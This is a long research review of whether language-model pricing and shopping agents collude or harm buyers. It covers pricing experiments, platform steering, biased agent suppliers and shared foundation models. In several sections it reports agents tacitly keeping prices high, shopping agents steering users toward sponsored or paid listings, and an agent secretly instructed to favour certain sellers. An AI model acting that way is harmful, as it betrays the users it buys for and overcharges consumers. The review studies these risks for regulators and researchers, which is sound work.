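Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents earned almost the full monopoly profit, while Llama agents lost money. In typical runs with three sellers, Qwen-2.5 32B cut its price to cost and Llama stayed below cost throughout. The positive scores may be somewhat too high, though correcting them would not change the ranking. Sonnet averaged 1.04 with the profit prompt, which should be impossible, and the benchmark profits in Lee and Park's appendix are lower than the demand formula implies.

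Sceptics can fairly conclude that language models do not all set prices in the same way. But the models that undercut each other were all small and free to download, while the three commercial models all kept prices above the competitive level. This is less reassuring, because a firm whose agent sells at a loss will soon look for another.

Whether agents keep prices high also depends on how firms use their models. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied two sellers of an identical product, where the cheaper one takes every buyer. They first tested all 28 possible pairings of seven standard learning programs, and 25 ended near the competitive price after ten million periods. Language-model agents kept prices high when they set a new price every period after reading the full record of rivals' prices. Agents that updated only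 every 25 periods, from a summary of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. The second set-up needs far fewer calls to the model, so a firm selling cheap goods might choose it to save money.

### Whether a high price is collusion at all

GPT-5-mini's price of 2.31 raises the possibility that agents sometimes charge too much by mistake. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports the same problem in a small pilot with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6-Luna. Five pairs of agents played 30 periods in the market that Fish and colleagues used. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding once both agents had charged between about 1.70 and 2.32 in two periods. Three pairs met that test, and the other two stayed above the monopoly price.

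Cahyono then continued the three colluding markets for ten more periods in each of three ways. With the same agents, both firms stayed in the collusive range in all 30 periods. When a fresh agent replaced one of them, both firms were in that range in only 9 of 30 periods, and when fresh agents replaced both, in 1 of 30. But the new agents opened near the highest price the prompt allowed, so replacing a colluding agent ended the collusion by raising prices, not by restoring competition. Three markets are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Cahyono dropped the pilot because fresh agents had no competitive starting point to return to.

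Lee found a similar pattern in more runs. Four sellers that all used GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, charged 2.62 on average when the monopoly price was 2.05, and they earned less than they would have by competing. Their plans were, in effect, to stay near the other sellers' prices, so prices drifted toward those of whichever seller had moved last.

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) go further and question the benchmark. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, they recreated a classic 1962 trading experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private limit between 0.75 and 3.25, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. In each of five rounds, agents took turns at random to post bids and offers, for up to 300 turns, and a trade happened as soon as a bid met an offer. If everyone competes, such a market should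 reach six trades per round at a price of 2.00. The table gives the results for the fifth round, with the language-model figures averaged over ten runs.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Spread of prices around 2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
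| People, 1962 | 6 | 2.03 | 3.5% | Not reported |

Human traders came close to the competitive price within five rounds, but none of the models fully did. Most agents improved on the best current offer by one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 agents in particular waited to trade until the gap between bids and offers had nearly closed, so rounds often ended before profitable trades could happen. Struski and colleagues argue that if agents can miss the competitive price without colluding, a price above it is poor evidence of collusion.

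That argument is strong against studies that report only prices, but it does not apply to all the experiments. A five-round auction with 22 traders gives agents little time to learn, but the myopic DeepSeek pair found the competitive price almost exactly. The patient pair differed only in its discount factor, so the gap between the two pairs' prices, 1.47 and 1.80, reflects how much the agents cared about the future. Researchers need to make this comparison for every model they test, because the result for GPT-5-mini was so different.

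High prices can also arise from ordinary pricing methods. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that estimate demand from their own past sales, ignore their rivals and charge whatever looks most profitable. It proves that if such firms start by trying out similar prices, they can all end up above the competitive level without coordinating or punishing one another.

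Buyers overpay in all of these cases, but how long this lasts depends on the cause. A firm that has overpriced by mistake has a reason to cut its price, because it would earn more, while colluding firms are already making good money and have no such reason. Profit is therefore a better sign of collusion than price, and a rival's response to a price cut is better still. Some agents fall between mistaken overpricing and collusion. In Lee's experiment, markets of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents captured more than 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. But after the first 30 periods, these agents responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five, so a determined rival could easily exploit their high prices.

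### The older doubts about Q-learning

Economists made a version of this argument before language models set any prices. Calvano and colleagues had found that Q-learning programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. In *Artificial Collusion*, a 2022 working paper, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and saw "no immediate reason for alarm". They give several reasons in the later journal version. The programs learn to collude only over periods too long to matter to a firm. Competitors must also use the same algorithm with the same settings and the same set of possible prices, and start it at the same moment. They must then keep using it, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried earned more. The researchers argue that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate this closely.

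Results from other learning methods also suggest that collusion is fragile. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), Q-learning programs usually earned profits about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the same market, no-regret programs, which learn to do at least as well as the best fixed price in hindsight, settled on competitive prices.

The objection about time mostly no longer applies, because language models are fast. The objection about synchronisation is harder to dismiss, because most experiments still give every seller the same model and the same prompt on the same day.

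### The reply: few sellers and similar tools

Those who expect collusion reply that many real markets resemble the experiments more than sceptics suppose. Two airlines may share a route, and a small town may have three petrol stations. Keppo and colleagues' own agents colluded most successfully with two or three sellers. Firms can also end up with the same tools without a secret agreement, because a few companies supply most agents and merchants give them similar goals. Most online sellers can also see their rivals' posted prices, although they couldn't see private quotes to shopping agents.

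Both sides cite the finding that pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations only where all the local competitors had adopted it. Those who think collusion is fragile take this as a sign that one seller with a different pricing method is enough to protect buyers. Their opponents expect that protection to disappear as more sellers adopt the software.

Some direct evidence also suggests that differences between agents are not enough to prevent collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Fish and colleagues' results held when the agents differed. In Lee's markets of four sellers, mixing models from different suppliers made no significant difference overall. Mixed markets captured 31% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, against 40% for uniform ones. Only a market with four different models was clearly less collusive than the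 uniform ones, at 2%. Such a market would be uncommon, because if four sellers each picked one of four suppliers at random, all four would choose differently only about 9% of the time.

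## The view that the larger harm comes from the companies that supply the agents

People who hold this view worry less about rival sellers than about the firm between the sellers and the buyer. That firm may be a marketplace that ranks products, a company that supplies shopping agents, or both. It can charge merchants for access to buyers, as Colville warned, and it can steer buyers towards the merchants that pay most. Neither tactic needs coordination among sellers, so both could work in markets where collusion would fail.

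In the earlier two-seller example, a supplier that charged a fee of 10 on every sale would cost buyers as much as a cartel charging the monopoly price. Each extra seller makes a cartel harder to sustain, but even a hundred competing sellers would all add the fee to their prices. The supplier's power depends instead on whether sellers can reach buyers some other way. As long as agents place fewer than 1% of online orders, a shop that refuses to pay the fee loses few sales.

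### How a platform and its sellers exploit the same weakness

Steering can also arise without anyone planning it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market where a platform ranks the products, sellers write the descriptions, and an AI agent does the shopping. The agent has biases that can be exploited, such as favouring whatever it reads first. The platform learns that it can profit by selling the top places, and the sellers learn which wording wins orders. The platform and the sellers never communicate, but each side's tactic can make the other's more effective.

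The simulated market has six sellers, one platform and one agent that buys for all consumers. Prices are fixed. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and costs 0.49, while the worst has a quality of 0.20 and costs 0.32. A consumer's gain is quality minus price, which is 0.41 for the best product and −0.12 for the worst.

The platform and the sellers are Q-learning programs. In each round, the platform decides how much weight its ranking gives to sellers' bids and to quality. It also decides which product gets a badge such as "Top Pick", and whether to show a decoy, an option that makes another product look better by comparison. Each seller decides how much to bid for a high place and how aggressively to optimise its description. Affonso ran the market 100 times, for 20,000 rounds each time, and measured the last 40% of each run.

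The agent is a formula, not a language model. It gives each product a score of

0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias,

and its chance of buying a product is proportional to e raised to that score. The bias term adds 0.90 for a place in the top three, another 0.40 for first place, 1.20 for a badge, 0.40 for a helpful decoy and up to 1.50 for an optimised description.

| Who adapts | Average consumer gain | Change |
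|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects simply added together, consumers would lose 27.0% and regain 9.6%, for a net loss of 17.4%. They actually lost 37.1%, more than twice as much. Sellers acting alone helped consumers because better products earned more per sale, so their sellers could spend more on descriptions, and the platform still ranked those products first. When the platform sold its rankings, the worst product's share of orders rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

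Affonso therefore calls the platform a gatekeeper. In further runs with a fixed ranking rule, the sellers' tactics helped consumers as long as the rule gave quality at least about a third of the weight. When the rule counted only bids, the same tactics cut consumers' gain by 69%.

### What the result rests on

Affonso took the size of each bias from earlier research. The closest match to real shopping is *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the listings 77% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. Other studies found position effects in older models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 2. The badge effect is the largest number in the formula, but it comes from research on how consumers respond to badges, so it may not apply to agents. Position bias alone produced a 29.4% loss and badges alone 22.1%, so a newer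 model without one of these biases could still be vulnerable to the other.

The formula also makes the agent almost indifferent to the products. Before any bias, the scores of the best and worst products differ by only about 0.05, while being listed first adds 1.30. An agent with these weights and no biases would choose almost at random, and its users would gain about 0.14 per purchase, less than they gained in the exploited market. Consumers do well in the fair market because the platform puts the best product first and the agent tends to pick whatever is first. The 37% loss therefore measures what happens when the platform stops doing this for an agent that can barely tell good products from bad ones. In a version with three times the weight on quality and equal biases, the joint harm still exceeded the sum of the separate effects, but by 10.6 percentage points instead of 19.7.

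The "more than double" figure is weaker evidence than the 37% loss. According to the published payoffs, the platform earns only a commission on the winning seller's bid. In the platform-only runs the sellers bid nothing, so the platform earned nothing under any ranking. The 27% fall in those runs therefore can't show what a profit-seeking platform would do by itself, and it is unclear what the 17.4% benchmark means.

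The simulation fixes prices, so it also can't show whether consumers lose more to a platform than to a cartel. Consumers in the simulation lose by getting worse products, and sellers can't lower their prices to win them back.

The simulated platform also doesn't supply the agent. An independent supplier would have good reason to fix its agent's biases, since better purchases attract users. But a marketplace that runs its own shopping agent, as Amazon does with Rufus, has less reason to fix biases that make its top listing positions valuable.

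### What regulators fear

The CMA describes the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant". An agent built to maximise sales or engagement could steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less. This steering is harder to spot if the agent tailors it to each user, because there is no common pattern to notice. Users may also find it hard to switch to a rival's agent, because it would lack their stored preferences and history.

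The fullest analysis is in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), the French text of the opinion cited earlier. The authority is mainly concerned about control over what buyers see. A search engine or shop typically lists at least ten results on its first page, while an agent picks out a few. Merchants told the authority that they could not work out how agents choose, and some feared that agents would stop showing small shops that couldn't pay for privileged treatment. Buyers also can't easily check whether a better offer existed.

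Agent developers replied that their advertising systems are separate from the systems that write answers. The authority noted that its inquiry had made no similar finding about commercial partnerships. It also passed on a warning that an agent that automatically reorders the same washing powder every month may miss a cheaper one, so a single biased choice could cost the buyer money for years.

The opinion treats collusion as a more distant risk. If shops relied on only a few different agents, their prices could align without anyone intending it. When a buyer's agent deals with a seller's agent, the authority worries about bias in which offers the seller's agent makes and which one the buyer's agent accepts. It compares this to a platform favouring its own services. In July it concluded that algorithmic cartels were not a realistic prospect because agents could not yet negotiate or truly represent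 a buyer. Meta's Muse, released in North America two months later, negotiates, so that reasoning is already out of date there.

*The Future of Agentic AI* describes both lock-in and algorithmic collusion as potentially significant, and does not single out suppliers in the same way. It comes from the DRCF, the forum through which the CMA works with three other UK regulators.

Some evidence suggests that steering works on people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue. Substantially more readers picked a randomly chosen "sponsored" title when a chatbot actively promoted such titles than when search results gave them paid placement. But the readers who used these chatbots were not significantly less willing to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so it is unclear how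 much the steering harmed them. An agent that buys without asking its user could choose a sponsored product without having to persuade anyone.

### Why a supplier might serve its users anyway

The free-market reply is that a supplier profits from being useful. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a monopoly AI platform that sells both subscriptions and advertising. Better answers make its advertising more valuable, because the platform understands more precisely what the user wants. But users also lose more when advertisers distort better answers, so even a monopolist has some reason to limit the distortion.

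In another model, from *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a platform can increase both its own profit and consumers' total gains by supplying an agent that picks what each consumer truly prefers. This happens only with some combinations of products on the platform, and some consumers can lose even when consumers as a whole gain. One agent developer told the French authority that small merchants could benefit too, because an agent can match a product to a request regardless of the shop's size.

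Users can also defend themselves with little effort, at least for now. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve language models that had a reason to recommend sponsored products. A user prompt of about thirty tokens (word fragments) removed the effect in every model, although it did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. This defence suits what ICLE, a US law and economics centre, calls assistants, which work on a task that the user starts and defines. It offers less protection when an agent acts on its own initiative and the user never sees a comparison.

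Competition between intermediaries may also limit the harm. Amazon has blocked outside agents from its shop, and in March 2026 it obtained a court order against one supplier, Perplexity, though the order was on hold in July pending an appeal. Amazon says it is protecting customers' data and their experience of the site, while Perplexity says Amazon is protecting its advertising revenue. Outside agents would make it harder for a marketplace to sell its top places, because shoppers would no longer be a captive audience. If Amazon keeps those agents out, its customers will have to rely on Amazon's own agent.

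### One supplier on both sides of a trade

The conflict of interest is greatest when one company supplies both the shopping agent and the seller agent. Anthropic tried this in Project Deal, a test marketplace where AI agents represented both buyers and sellers.

The shopper in the earlier example will pay up to $600 for a dishwasher. If the shop will accept $530, any price between the two suits both sides. An independent shopping agent has to guess the shop's limit, but a supplier whose systems hold both figures could decide who gets the $70 difference.

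Suppose the supplier charges the shop 3% of the price. It earns $18 if the price is $600 and $15.90 if it is $530, so favouring the shop in the negotiation earns it only $2.10 more. If another shop sells the same machine for $550 and pays an 8% fee, the supplier earns $44 by choosing that shop, compared with $16.50 from a shop that charges the same price but pays 3%. A percentage fee therefore gives the supplier much more reason to bias the choice of shop than to bias the negotiation.

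Fees are one pressure on the companies that supply agents, and the risk of losing merchants is another. A merchant whose agent negotiates thousands of sales can measure how well the agent bargains and threaten to change supplier, while someone who buys one dishwasher a decade can't do either.

A supplier that used one model for both sides could also favour buyers or sellers by accident. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargained over simulated supply contracts. The company that made a model was a better predictor of which side gained more than the model's capability. Buyers received between 52.7% and 91.4% of the gains with Alibaba's Qwen models, but less than half with four of the nine models tested.

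A human agent owes loyalty to the client and may not secretly profit from the deal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a platform that secretly instructs its shopping agent to prefer certain sellers even when others are cheaper. Such an agent breaches that duty by working partly for the platform. But because it is not a person, it seems free to take benefits that a human agent could not.

A shared supplier can also help both sides. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) studies a neutral model that owes duties to both parties, learns each one's interests in confidence and proposes a replacement for their deal. For instance, it might find that the shopper would accept a week's delay in return for a discount that the shop would be glad to give. The new deal takes effect only if both accept it, so neither has to take a deal it likes less than the old one, though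 one party may still get only a small share of the improvement.

### Whether "collusion" is the right word

Affonso defends the term on the grounds that independent firms converge without an agreement on conduct that harms buyers, as in tacit collusion among sellers. The term also draws attention to harm that an investigator could miss by examining the platform or the sellers separately. In the simulation, the sellers' optimised descriptions were helpful until the platform sold its rankings.

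On the opposite view, firms collude when they would otherwise compete but hold back. A platform and its sellers are not rivals, and Affonso accepts that neither is tempted to defect, so retaliation has nothing to deter. By that standard, they are jointly exploiting a weak agent rather than colluding.

The choice of word affects which law applies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets*, a law firm's note on UK law, treats favouritism by dominant agent suppliers as a possible abuse of dominance and lists steering consumers as a separate risk. Neither requires proof of coordination. Affonso argues that competition law leaves a gap here because it focuses on agreements, but the gap is narrower than this argument implies. The CMA says that an agent that steers or misleads consumers against their economic interests is likely to break consumer law already. The law is harder to apply when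 an agent that isn't designed to mislead is swayed by a paid ranking, because its supplier has misled nobody and the platform may only have sold advertising.

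## Whether a shared foundation model coordinates competing sellers

Rival shops buy their agents from a few suppliers, so two competitors can get their prices from the same foundation model without knowing it. Economists call it monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one model, which makes their choices correlated. A shared model might let sellers settle on a common price without talking.

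A shared foundation model could coordinate competing sellers through three channels. With correlated advice, two shops describe similar conditions to the same model and get similar prices back. With pooled retraining, the provider updates the model on both shops' results, so the model learns which advice is profitable when both follow it. With self-prediction, an agent works from the fact or assumption that its rival runs on the same model, and predicts that the rival will make the same choices it does.

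### Two sellers who ask the same model

*Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026) combines correlated advice with pooled retraining. The paper was first released in January as *LLM Collusion* and revised in June. In each round, two sellers ask the same model for a price, and it recommends a high or a low one. Each seller's profit depends on both prices and on r, a number between 1 and 2 that measures how profitable high prices are.

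| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller prices high | 2r | r |
| Seller prices low | 2 + r | 2 |

If r is 1.5, each seller earns 3 when both price high and 2 when both price low. When their prices differ, the low-priced seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. A seller deciding for itself in a single round would always price low, because it would earn 3.5 instead of 3 if the other priced high, and 2 instead of 1.5 if the other priced low.

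The model's propensity, θ, is the probability that it leans towards high prices in a given round. Its output fidelity, ρ, is the probability that the advice a seller receives matches that leaning, and it ranges from 0.5 (pure noise) to 1. Both sellers face the same leaning, but errors in the advice are independent across sellers, so both receive advice to set high prices with probability θρ² + (1 − θ)(1 − ρ)².

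After each batch of rounds, the provider retrains the model by comparing what sellers earned after high and low advice:

new log-odds of θ = old log-odds + step size × (average profit after high advice − average profit after low advice).

The log-odds are log(θ / (1 − θ)), so θ rises whenever high advice has earned more.

This rule compares what sellers earned, not what one seller would have earned by switching. With perfect fidelity, both sellers always get the same advice. High advice earns 2r, which is 3 when r is 1.5, and low advice earns 2, so retraining favours high prices. The retraining data never include the 3.5 that a seller could have made by undercutting. With pure noise, the rival is equally likely to price high or low whatever the seller does. For the same r, high advice then earns (3 + 1.5)/2 = 2.25 and low advice earns (3.5 + 2)/2 = 2.75, so retraining favours low prices.

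### How reliable the advice has to be

The switch between these outcomes comes at a definite fidelity. Take a model with no leaning, θ = 0.5, and let m be the probability that the sellers get the same advice, which is ρ² + (1 − ρ)². The average profits are

high advice: 2rm + r(1 − m) = r + rm,

low advice: 2m + (2 + r)(1 − m) = 2 + r − rm.

High advice earns more when m > 1/r. Solving for ρ gives the threshold

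ρ = [1 + √((2 − r)/r)] / 2.

For r = 1.5, the sellers must get the same advice more than two-thirds of the time, which requires a fidelity above about 0.789. The fidelity threshold is 0.908 for r = 1.2 and 0.667 for r = 1.8, so the advice can be less reliable when high prices are more profitable.

If high advice does not earn more at θ = 0.5, it does not earn more at any other propensity, so retraining always leads to low prices below the threshold. Above the threshold, the result depends on the model's starting propensity. With r = 1.5 and a fidelity of 0.85, a starting propensity below 0.154 falls to 0, and a higher one settles at 0.846. The propensity stays below 1 because low advice from such a model is usually a slip, and the rival is probably pricing high. A seller who follows the low advice then earns 3.5, and retraining lowers the propensity.

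At 0.846, both sellers price high in about 61% of rounds, both price low in 13%, and their prices differ in the rest. Each earns 2.74 on average, about three-quarters of the way from 2 to 3. Cao and Hu point out that the occasional low prices would make it harder for an authority to detect the pattern. With perfect fidelity, the propensity rises to 1 from any starting point above 0.

### Why low temperature and rare retraining raise the risk

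Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a language model's output. Firms keep it low for pricing because they want prices they can reproduce and explain. In Cao and Hu's model, a low temperature makes high prices more likely because it raises fidelity, possibly past the threshold.

How often the provider retrains matters because a small batch gives a noisy estimate of which advice earns more. A streak of bad luck can then push a model that was moving toward high prices below 0.154. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size, starting at θ = 0.5 with a fidelity of 0.85. Prices ended up high in 15% of runs when the provider retrained after every round, 70% with batches of 4 rounds, 95% with 16 and 100% with 64. They argue that real batches are very large because providers release major updates only every six to twelve months.

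Larger batches raise the risk only for models that start above 0.154, and they make low prices more certain for the rest. Cao and Hu expect real models to start high because business texts describe the benefits of avoiding price wars. They cite an experiment by Robinson and Burden in which language models cooperated 98% of the time when the researchers presented a game as a real business situation and 37% of the time when they set it in an imaginary world.

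The time between retrainings matters less than this argument suggests. A shop that reprices every hour completes 64 rounds in under three days, so even weekly retraining would count as infrequent. Retraining less often also slows the shift towards high prices. With the simulation's step sizes, a model would need roughly 50 retrainings to raise its propensity for high prices from 0.5 to 0.8, or at least 25 years at one every six months. The step size is arbitrary, so this isn't a forecast, but if a general-purpose model causes collusion soon, it will probably have tended towards high prices from the start.

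### How well the assumptions hold

Cao and Hu leave markets with more than two sellers to later work. The more sellers there are, the less likely the model is to recommend high prices to all of them. At a fidelity of 0.85, a model leaning towards high prices recommends them to both of two sellers 72% of the time, to all of four 52% of the time and to all of ten 20% of the time.

A shared model coordinates the sellers only if it leans the same way for both at the same moment, which is a strong assumption. If the model drew a new leaning for each seller, their advice would be independent, and low advice would earn 2 − r more than high advice at every propensity. Near-identical questions about the same market could produce a shared leaning, but shops with different costs, stock and instructions would get less similar answers.

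In Lee's experiment with markets of four sellers, all 220 agents built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 built on Claude Haiku 4.5 opened at exactly 2.50, even though Lee left the temperature at its ordinary setting. Opening prices from GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model varied widely, so fidelity depends on the model as well as on the temperature.

The same experiment shows a limit of Cao and Hu's analysis, which allows only two prices. Their high price is always profitable when both sellers charge it, but a shared model can also lead rivals to set a price so high that it hurts both them and their customers. Gemini opened at 3.00, far above Lee's monopoly price of 2.05. In 4 of the 20 markets where every seller used Gemini, the sellers stayed at 3.00 and each earned less than half the competitive profit.

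Cao and Hu also assume that sellers follow the advice. Sometimes ignoring it and picking at random has the same effect as lower fidelity. If both sellers did so in more than about 18% of rounds, a fidelity of 0.85 would fall below the threshold. But sellers have a reason to ignore the advice selectively. A seller that knows its rival follows the advice can undercut whenever the advice is high and earn 3.5 instead of 3, and Cao and Hu's model includes no punishment for this. The high prices therefore lack the retaliation that sustains tacit collusion, and they last only while sellers trust the advice more than their own calculations.

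People do not always follow a collusive adviser. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gave participants an algorithm that used highly collusive strategies and made collusion worthwhile for each of them. In the first of five repeated games, participants who could let it set their prices charged more than a group without it. By the last game, they charged less than that group, as did participants who only received the algorithm's recommendations.

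### Whether providers retrain on sellers' profits

Cao and Hu cite three data policies to support the retraining assumption. Google trains on adult Gemini users' conversations by default, Anthropic made data sharing the default for consumer accounts in August 2025, and xAI offers developers $150 a month in credits for their data. But a shop that automates its pricing would more likely use a business or developer account. Only xAI's policy is aimed at developers, and they must opt in.

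None of these policies describes retraining a model on what sellers earn. To do that, a provider would have to learn the profit that followed each piece of advice and reward the model accordingly. Cao and Hu suggest that the provider could use sellers' behaviour instead, since a seller that keeps following the advice is presumably doing well, but this is a much weaker signal than profit.

In one respect, the assumption is easier to meet than it seems. The update uses each seller's own price and profit, so data from only one of the two shops would push the model in the same direction on average, as long as the rival was following the same model. Specialised pricing services such as RealPage, which pooled landlords' data to recommend rents, come closest to meeting the assumption. Alibaba could also meet it on its marketplace Xianyu, because it can see which of its recommended prices lead to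 sales.

Correlated advice can hurt buyers without any retraining. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) shows in a game-theoretic model that consumers lose more as firms' predictions become more correlated. If one firm overestimates what a customer will pay, a rival with the same algorithm will probably make the same mistake, whereas one with a different algorithm may quote less.

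### Whether copies of a model choose alike

Agents that cannot communicate could still settle on a price if it stood out to all of them as a focal point. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on focal points. They reused 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and measured how often two randomly chosen answers matched. Models from the same family, such as Llama or Qwen, matched substantially more often than a mixed group did.

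The mixed group of models could also miss an answer that is obvious to people. When asked to choose the same prize from a list of five, most people chose money, and two of them would agree about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate, and two of their answers would agree about 54% of the time. More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked whichever option came first in a shuffled list. Two copies that did this would choose different answers if their lists began with different options.

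These questions rewarded only matching, but a seller can also gain by undercutting. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included games with that incentive. Two copies of each of 13 models played a single round without communicating, after being told that the other player was running the same model. A pair scored 0 if it did only as well as in the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, and 1 if it reached the best joint result.

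In the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Cao and Hu's payoffs, most of the open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also fell well short of 1. Even partial cooperation is surprising because a single round leaves no time for retaliation. Self-prediction would explain it. If a model predicts that its rival will make the same choice it does, it can expect to earn 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting.

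The advantage did not carry over to larger groups. In games with four to six players, the open models mostly scored below 0 once each player had three options, although the researchers did not test the two strongest models there because of the cost. Copies also did badly when the best result required them to choose differently, and several scored below −0.5. *The Symmetry Trap* proves that learning agents that start out identical can get stuck making the same choice. A shared model may therefore help sellers match a price but make it harder for them to divide up a market, unless something such as a difference in costs distinguishes them.

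Sinishaw and colleagues never told a model that it faced a different one, so some of the cooperation may not have come from sharing a model. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told some agents that they faced "another AI agent" and others that they faced themselves, though the opponent was really a different model. Over 20 rounds, two agents decided how many of their 10 points to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly.

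Agents told that they faced themselves gave about 2 to 3 points more per round when both had selfish instructions, but gave less when both were instructed to prioritise collective welfare. After Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and stopped asking for reasons, the change for selfish pairs shrank to between −0.6 and +0.5 points. Self-prediction can therefore affect behaviour, but so far the effect depends heavily on wording.

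### Markets with mixed models

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices in Lee's markets where two sellers used one model and two used another, as it should have if sharing a model were the main cause of high prices. The table shows the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that sellers captured.

| Models used by the four sellers | Mixed market | Average of the two same-model markets |
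|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |

Every mixture with Gemini captured more than the same-model average, and every other mixture captured less. Gemini agents opened highest and soon stopped adjusting, so their markets tended to settle at higher prices. No single pairing in the table is statistically convincing after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the pattern suggests that how a model sets prices matters more than whether rivals use the same model. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of firms using models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs using the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that pairing a larger model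 with a smaller one also made little difference.

Cao and Hu suggest that different models may share a leaning, because providers train on much the same public text and some train smaller models to imitate a competitor's larger one. If so, part of their argument would still hold when sellers use different models. Even so, they conclude that using several providers pushes a market towards competition.

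Sellers may have their own reason to avoid their rivals' model. In the markets that mixed Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 on average and the Gemini sellers 1.85. That small difference let the DeepSeek sellers close 87% of the gap to monopoly profit, against 59% for the Gemini sellers, who rarely responded to being undercut. A firm that noticed this would want the agent that sets lower prices.

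### A developer that sells to both rivals

Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, finds that a profit-seeking developer that sells a pricing algorithm to competing firms would not design it to raise the average price. The developer might have a reason to make the algorithm less aggressive, since it may compete against itself, and firms that earn more with it would pay more for it. But if the algorithm raised the average price, a firm whose rival had bought it could choose not to buy it and undercut the rival, and the developer would lose a customer.

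The developer instead makes prices react more strongly to demand, which firms without the algorithm cannot observe in time. Suppose each firm sells a − 2 × its own price + its rival's price, and each unit costs 10. Slack and busy periods are equally common, and a is 50 in slack periods and 90 in busy ones. Harrington's conditions then give the following prices and profits, before the developer's fee.

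| How firms set prices | Slack price | Busy price | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed price | 30 | 30 | 30 | 800 |
| Each firm's own algorithm | 23.3 | 36.7 | 30 | 889 |
| Both buy the developer's algorithm | 20 | 40 | 30 | 900 |

Buyers lose even though the average price stays at 30, because they buy more in busy periods, when the developer's algorithm charges the most. Harrington shows that the harm grows as the firms' products become more similar.

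The result depends on the developer charging a fixed fee and on its algorithm being unable to tell whether the rival also uses it. Harrington imposes both restrictions because a developer that earned a share of rivals' profits, or whose algorithm recognised its own copies, could run a cartel. The provider of a general-purpose model earns money from many kinds of work and has little reason to raise prices in any one market. But an agent built on that model might recognise a copy of itself, and self-prediction could then undo Harrington's reassuring result. In later work, *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington accepts that a third party may have reason to recommend prices above the competitive level even without its clients' knowledge.

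In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, Harrington (2024) also proposes a statistical test for courts. The average price among adopters should rise with the number of adopters if firms coordinated their decisions to adopt an algorithm, but not if each decided alone. In Cao and Hu's model, however, advice becomes correlated only once both rivals use the same foundation model. Prices could then rise with the number of adopters even though the firms never agreed on anything, and the test would wrongly indicate an agreement.

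### An experiment that would isolate sharing

Existing experiments cannot separate the effect of sharing a model from the behavior of particular models. When Lee replaced two Claude sellers with Gemini sellers, the sellers no longer all used the same model, but the Gemini sellers also opened at a higher price.

Researchers could avoid this by fine-tuning several copies of one model separately, until each set the same prices on average but made its own mistakes. They could then compare markets where every seller used the same copy with markets where each used a different one. Any gap in profits would measure the effect of correlated advice. To measure self-prediction, they could tell half the agents in each group that their rivals ran on the same model and the other half that their rivals ran on different models, regardless of the truth.

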